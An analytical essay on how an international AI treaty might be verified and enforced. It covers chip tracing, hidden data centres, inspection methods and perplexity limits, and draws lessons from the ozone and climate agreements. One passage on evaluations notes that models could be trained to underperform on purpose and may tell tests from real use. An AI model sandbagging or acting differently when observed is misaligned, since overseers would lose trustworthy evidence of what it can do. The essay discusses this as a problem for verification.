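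A register could record each new chip from the factory to the data centre. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced, still enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what it could do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing cloud companies with a formula for the total computation *C* that a customer has used:

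$$C = F \times u \times t \times N$$

*F* is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, *u* is the share of that peak it achieves, *t* is the time in seconds and *N* is the number of chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of it. Rearranging the formula gives how long a secret site would need for a training run of a given size.

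| H100s at the site | Power | Chance of finding it | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very hard to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually find it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits inside a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |

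Inspectors can ignore small sites if a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. But if 10<sup>24</sup> is enough, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, computers in an ordinary-looking container could exceed that limit within a year. Developers keep learning to do more with less computation, so a treaty that is easy to enforce when governments sign it could become unenforceable later. Developers could also split one training run across several small sites.

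The estimate of what satellites can see rests on a single study. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also make a site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would help find the largest sites, but one drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out, because that is a normal load for a mid-sized business and there are millions of those.

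### Finding out what the chips are doing

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count chips and install cameras if governments let them in. Most other methods need years of research.

| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips still there? | Visits, seals and cameras | Works now, with access |
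| Where is a chip that nobody can visit? | Timing its replies to known servers | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| What is a data centre computing? | Network monitoring and repeating samples of its work | Needs new equipment and research |
| What can a model do? | Evaluations on a computer that both sides trust | Early versions possible soon |
| Is anyone hiding something? | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Works now, but less well in closed societies |

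Timing works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 km away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

It is much harder to learn what a chip is computing without also learning military or commercial secrets. The same dilemma defeated Baruch's plan. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix the content of a computation without revealing it. Software in a neutral data centre that both countries had built and checked would later confirm that the real computation matched the code and obeyed the rules, without showing either country the other's data.

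Repeating a small random sample of the work could be enough. If a share *p* of the pieces breaks the rules and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one in every 100 pieces of a data centre's recorded work were forbidden, inspectors who reran 300 pieces would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rerunning covers only recorded work, so inspectors would also have to check that the data centre had no spare chips or time for unrecorded work.

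Network equipment could provide some of that assurance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world to record traffic for later checks. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.

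Harack and colleagues conclude that compliance with rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort. Separate monitoring equipment could take only months to design and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. For AI in weapons, they expect even five years of work to allow only limited verification. Trump and Xi therefore could not easily check whether the other was keeping to their understanding about human control of military decisions.

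Their assumptions about technology and secrecy are deliberately pessimistic, which makes the conclusion more credible, but their assumptions about politics are optimistic. Governments would have to start paying for five years of serious effort before they had agreed on a treaty, and at METR's latest rate the time horizon of AI models would double more than 16 times in those five years.

Governments that needed an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusive inspections or simpler rules. The simplest rule would be to switch chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without knowing anything about its software. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, as it was for the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty.

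Evaluations raise other problems. Inspectors must be sure that they are testing the model the developer actually uses, and that the test reveals everything that model can do. A developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, and some models already seem able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A failed test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but these problems make a pass weaker evidence that it is safe.

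Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument would detect. If a secret project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the same formula gives an 87% chance that someone will. But people in a police state don't decide independently. The Soviet Union began secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the 1970s. The programme had many thousands of workers, but about 15 years passed before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

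Inspectors would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month. That would be too slow for a site that could finish a forbidden training run in three days, so large data centres would have to be monitored continuously. Somebody would also have to act on what the inspectors find. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that obeying the rules is in each side's interest. Wagman used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, a field in which countries cooperate without much trust.

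### What to limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, in the original sense of the word, than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

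Their suggested yardstick, which came from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It is another way of expressing pretraining loss, *L*:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. When OpenAI's loss on its own code began to fall by 0.156 a year, its perplexity began to fall by about 14% a year, compared with about 2% before.

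Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on perplexity accounts for more efficient training. The disadvantage is that inspectors have to run the model to measure perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside.

Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December included the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. A simple calculation supports his objection that companies could game such a limit. If a developer lowered every probability its model gave to the correct token by 3%, the model's perplexity would look about 3% worse, but the model would be just as capable. At the recent pace, that difference equals more than two months of progress. Inspectors could prevent this trick by running the original model themselves on secret text, but the developer would have to give them the original.

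Perplexity also doesn't show how an AI's abilities compare with a person's. In a 2022 study, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, long before it could do most of their work. The companies would need other tests to decide which level of perplexity was dangerous.

Kaplan also warned that companies would shift effort into reinforcement learning, much as the superpowers limited launchers in 1972 and then added warheads. Developers would have reason to improve whatever any single measure leaves out. Wagman instead proposes that governments agree on several warning signs, including how much AI research is done by AI, attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual growth in chip use. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep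 up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give governments more to argue about. Washington and Beijing still haven't agreed on the much simpler question of what counts as a serious incident for their planned alert channel. As in the 1972 agreement, they could start with what each side can count, by limiting large training runs. Inspectors can check those limits from the number of chips and how long they run, and the two governments could use perplexity and other tests to decide when to change them.

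## What the ozone and climate agreements show

Private companies build most frontier AI and sell it as a useful product. In that respect it is more like refrigerators and coal power than nuclear weapons. Governments have used treaties to try to control the worldwide side effects of such products. They succeeded with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but have done much worse with greenhouse gases.

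### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, were destroying the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

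In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to American self-interest. He cites the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, which are in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
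| Costs to the United States | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The cuts were worthwhile for it without a treaty, so it was a "privileged" group of one in Olson's sense. But other countries' use of CFCs was growing, and by 2100 American cuts alone would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer.

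These estimates were generous. A later global estimate put the benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of about five to one. The American agency had counted deaths as far ahead as 2165. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, in a response published with a later version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. Sunstein's explanation depends only on American officials having believed the numbers, and no systematic study at the time had concluded that the treaty was a bad deal.

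The dominance of a few large chemical companies also helped. The biggest, DuPont, at first fought the science, and one of its executives told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway, which gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes. By 1986 they had made good progress, and DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that competitors couldn't move production outside the treaty, a form of leakage. Britain, home of the rival producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted strict limits until that company also saw a market for substitutes.

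The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so they risked losing both suppliers and customers. India and China objected, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The treaty therefore gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and richer members set up a fund, initially of about $400 million, to help them switch from CFCs. Every country eventually joined, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

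### What happened to the ozone layer

Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. A hole still opens in it over Antarctica every southern spring. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and notes that ozone concentrations stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s. Because winds can affect the hole's size, a single year's hole is poor evidence for or against recovery.

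The treaty also has gaps. It lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, and some of these chemicals escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions, along with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Cheating on the ozone agreement has been fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than lawful sources could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Distant countries could not detect a secret AI training run by measuring the air.

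*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to halt advanced AI development outside a single international body, cites the switch from CFCs to the "safer" hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a precedent. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments noticed this in time to correct the mistake, and in 2016 they amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs too. HFC production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

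The bigger difficulty for AI is that frontier models have no good substitute. A company that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators that worked just as well, but one that gives up frontier AI can sell only less capable models.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators also started with a broad convention, in 1992, and left binding targets for later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to regulate AI in the same two steps. This method led to the Montreal Protocol two years after the first ozone convention, but also to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

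Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China, which is now the largest emitter. Sunstein reports that, according to influential analyses, the United States would lose from the treaty even if every country obeyed it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. The remaining countries all formally met their first targets, but several bought credits to do so, and the former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

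A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target. "There were no penalties for dropping out," the economist William Nordhaus said in a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an Austrian research institute.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took nearly the opposite approach. Each country chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but pays no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined. The United States, the second-largest emitter, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the treaty required very little of it.

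The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 50% more than in 1990. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the UN Environment Programme's findings, emissions would have to fall by 45% by 2035 to limit warming to a peak of 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. The new pledges, from about two-thirds of countries, would cut emissions by 11–15%. These pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026) reports that American emissions rose more than any other country's in 2025, largely because power companies returned to coal.

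The climate agreements have done some good. The UN report presents evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than in the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels give a country a selfish reason to cut emissions, much as substitutes for CFCs did.

### How large a treaty can be

Nobody can force a country to obey a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett reasoned that a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem.

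Suppose it costs a country 10 to act, and each country that acts gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. No country would act alone. If *k* countries sign a treaty and act, the payoffs are:

$$\text{member: } 3k - 10 \qquad \text{outsider: } 3k$$

| Members | Each member's payoff if all members act | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
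| 190 | 560 | No outsiders |

Three members would lose by acting, so they don't act. Four members would each gain 2 by acting. A fifth country would get 5 if it joined, but it already gets 12 as an outsider, so it stays out. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop acting, and the country that left gets nothing instead of 2. The stable treaty therefore has four members, whether there are ten countries in the world or 190. If all 190 countries acted, each would get 560.

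Larger benefits can reduce the number of countries that join a treaty. If each country's action gave everyone 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to make acting worthwhile, and a third country would prefer to free ride. A country acts without a treaty only when its own benefit exceeds its cost, as the United States would have done with CFCs.

The model's pessimistic result depends on its assumptions that countries are identical, that each either acts fully or not at all, and that nobody pays or punishes anyone else. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a treaty can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. The example gives an idea of why. If members counted only half of one another's gains when deciding whether to act, it would take six of them to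 make action seem worthwhile, and each of the six would know that its departure would end the arrangement.

A treaty with few members is much less of a problem for AI than for the climate, because most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Both countries would have to join, however, and nothing in the theory implies that they would.

### Penalties for outsiders

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would agree to cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from every country that stayed out. In Barrett's example, a country that joins pays 10 and gets back 3, a net loss of 7. A tariff that costs outsiders more than 7 would therefore make joining the better choice, however many countries have already joined. The first members have to be rich enough for their tariffs to cost outsiders that much.

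Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea with an economic model in *Climate Clubs*. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions, but small tariffs on outsiders were enough to create a large coalition that cut them substantially. The European Union's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement is a partial version of such a tariff, because it depends on the carbon emitted in making each product, not on whether the exporting country belongs to a club.

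An AI club could use access to its members' markets instead. This would pressure a company that hoped to sell to the EU's 450 million people, but not a military laboratory that sells nothing.

Chips would give a club more power because every large AI developer needs them, including armies. The countries that control the supply, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would have to agree to sell only to countries that accept safety rules. But American export controls currently apply to China however carefully it regulates AI, so they give Beijing no reason to regulate. If a club sold China chips in return for verified limits, Washington would have to give up part of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

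Countries can also use penalties to deter regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American companies. A European club that excluded American models might face a larger penalty than it could impose.

### A game about catastrophe

Penalties might be unnecessary when a danger has a clear threshold. If countries know exactly how much effort will prevent a disaster, and each knows that the others are doing their share, any country that cheats will bring the disaster on itself. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" under these conditions.

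Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each player about €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. They then chose privately how much to contribute.

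Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that a computerised wheel would choose a number between 100 and 200 after they had contributed. In half the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
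| 150 | €10–20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. The players' incentives explain the difference. When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and contributes 15 chips, a player who holds back five saves €5 and loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. For the person who buys it, an expensive chip is then worth:

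$$0.01 \times €15 + €0.05 = €0.20$$

It is worth €2 to the whole group but costs the buyer €1, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. They also behaved much as governments have on climate change. They proposed less than the safe amount, pledged less than they proposed, and contributed about half of what they pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested narrower ranges for the threshold. No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 135 and 165 chips or between 140 and 160, but four groups in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. This again fits the incentives, because an expensive chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer when the range is 20 chips wide and €1.55 when it is ten chips wide.

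Real dangers may become clearer as they approach. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six players ten rounds to contribute instead of one. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group contributed too little. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

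| What the players knew | Average total contributed | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But there were only ten groups of each kind, so the rise in success from 30% to 70% could have been due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups given that warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost just $22 a player.

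### An unknown threshold for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could permanently lose control of it, or whether such a threshold exists. The threshold is just as uncertain when measured in computation. GPT-4 exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft treaty without causing a disaster, and the danger point, if there is one, could be ten or a thousand times higher. In the experiments, even a range of 140 to 160 was too wide. A straightforward reading is that governments will announce ambitious goals for AI safety, promise less than those goals require, and do less than they promise.

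That reading may be too gloomy for extinction, because the result depends on the stakes. In the first experiment, if the catastrophe had cost each player more than €95 instead of €15, even the last expensive chip would have been worth its price to the buyer when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that believes in the danger would see extinction as far worse, relative to the cost of preventing it, than losing €15 was for a student. However, the students knew for certain that there was a threshold, and many governments doubt that AI has one. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so persuading governments that the danger is real could help even if nobody can say where it begins.

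There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on these games. The players were strangers in equal positions who could neither punish nor pay one another, and in the first experiment they decided only once. Governments negotiate for decades, and two of them matter far more to AI than the rest. In the ten-round game, groups with an uncertain threshold contributed about 85% as much as those with a known one, compared with about half in the single-round game. Repetition may not fully explain the difference, because the games differed in several ways. A group's success also depended on its total contribution, whereas one reckless AI developer might cause a disaster however careful the others were.

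The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that international cooperation can succeed. Nobody knew a precise threshold for the ozone layer either, but the treaty worked. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute its success partly to the trade restrictions, and they recommend that negotiators look for similar mechanisms instead of relying on fear of catastrophe.

### Agreeing on the evidence

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science. Its authors review thousands of studies, and government representatives then approve the summary line by line. This is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it in negotiations. The panel's first report, in 1990, helped prepare the 1992 climate convention. Its second, in 1995, found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, two years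 before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI report is faster partly because its authors have the final say over the text, but this also means that no government has committed itself to the findings. More countries back the UN's newer scientific panel, but it has a much shorter record.

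The larger difference is in the evidence. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Climate scientists have a long temperature record and well-tested physics. The AI report presents evidence of growing capabilities and of systems that misbehave, but experts disagree so widely about loss of control that the report describes their disagreement instead of settling it. Hatz notes that many proposals for an international AI body borrow from the IPCC. Such a body could tell governments what experts agree on, but it couldn't create agreement among experts about loss of control.

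Scientific agreement also does less to make governments act than its supporters often hope. Emissions kept rising long after the IPCC was confident that people were warming the planet, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel. By contrast, a serious warning and an affordable remedy were enough for governments to sign the Montreal Protocol a year before an American scientific panel firmly blamed CFCs for the ozone hole.

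### Is AI more like ozone or the climate?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries as conditions that made the Montreal Protocol possible. It adds that AI moves faster than climate change and has more immediate competitive stakes. Other conditions are more favourable to an agreement on AI.

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
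|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to act** | A few chemical companies | Nearly every country and industry | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| **Substitutes** | Good ones within a few years | Increasingly cheap for electricity | None for the most capable models |
| **Gain from acting alone** | Huge for the United States | Small for most countries | Large if the risk is even 1%, but disputed |
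| **Evidence of harm** | A measured hole | Measured warming | Real incidents, disputed forecasts |
| **Penalties for outsiders** | Trade limits | Almost none | Possible with chips, but nobody has agreed on any |

The problem of regulating AI is most like that of protecting the ozone layer in that few companies would have to change what they do, but some of the proposed changes would be expensive, as with climate change. The evidence of catastrophic harm is weaker for AI than for ozone depletion or climate change.

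The sacrifice depends on the rule. Mandatory testing before release is closer to a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while a long ban on superintelligence would demand a larger sacrifice than the Kyoto Protocol required of any country.

The order of events before Montreal suggests how testing rules might spread. The United States restricted spray cans at home in 1978, and in 1983 it began asking other countries to do the same. This would cost Americans almost nothing more because their companies had already paid for the change, and those companies had good reason to want foreign competitors to face the same rules. American AI companies might also lobby for an international testing standard if they already had to meet one at home.
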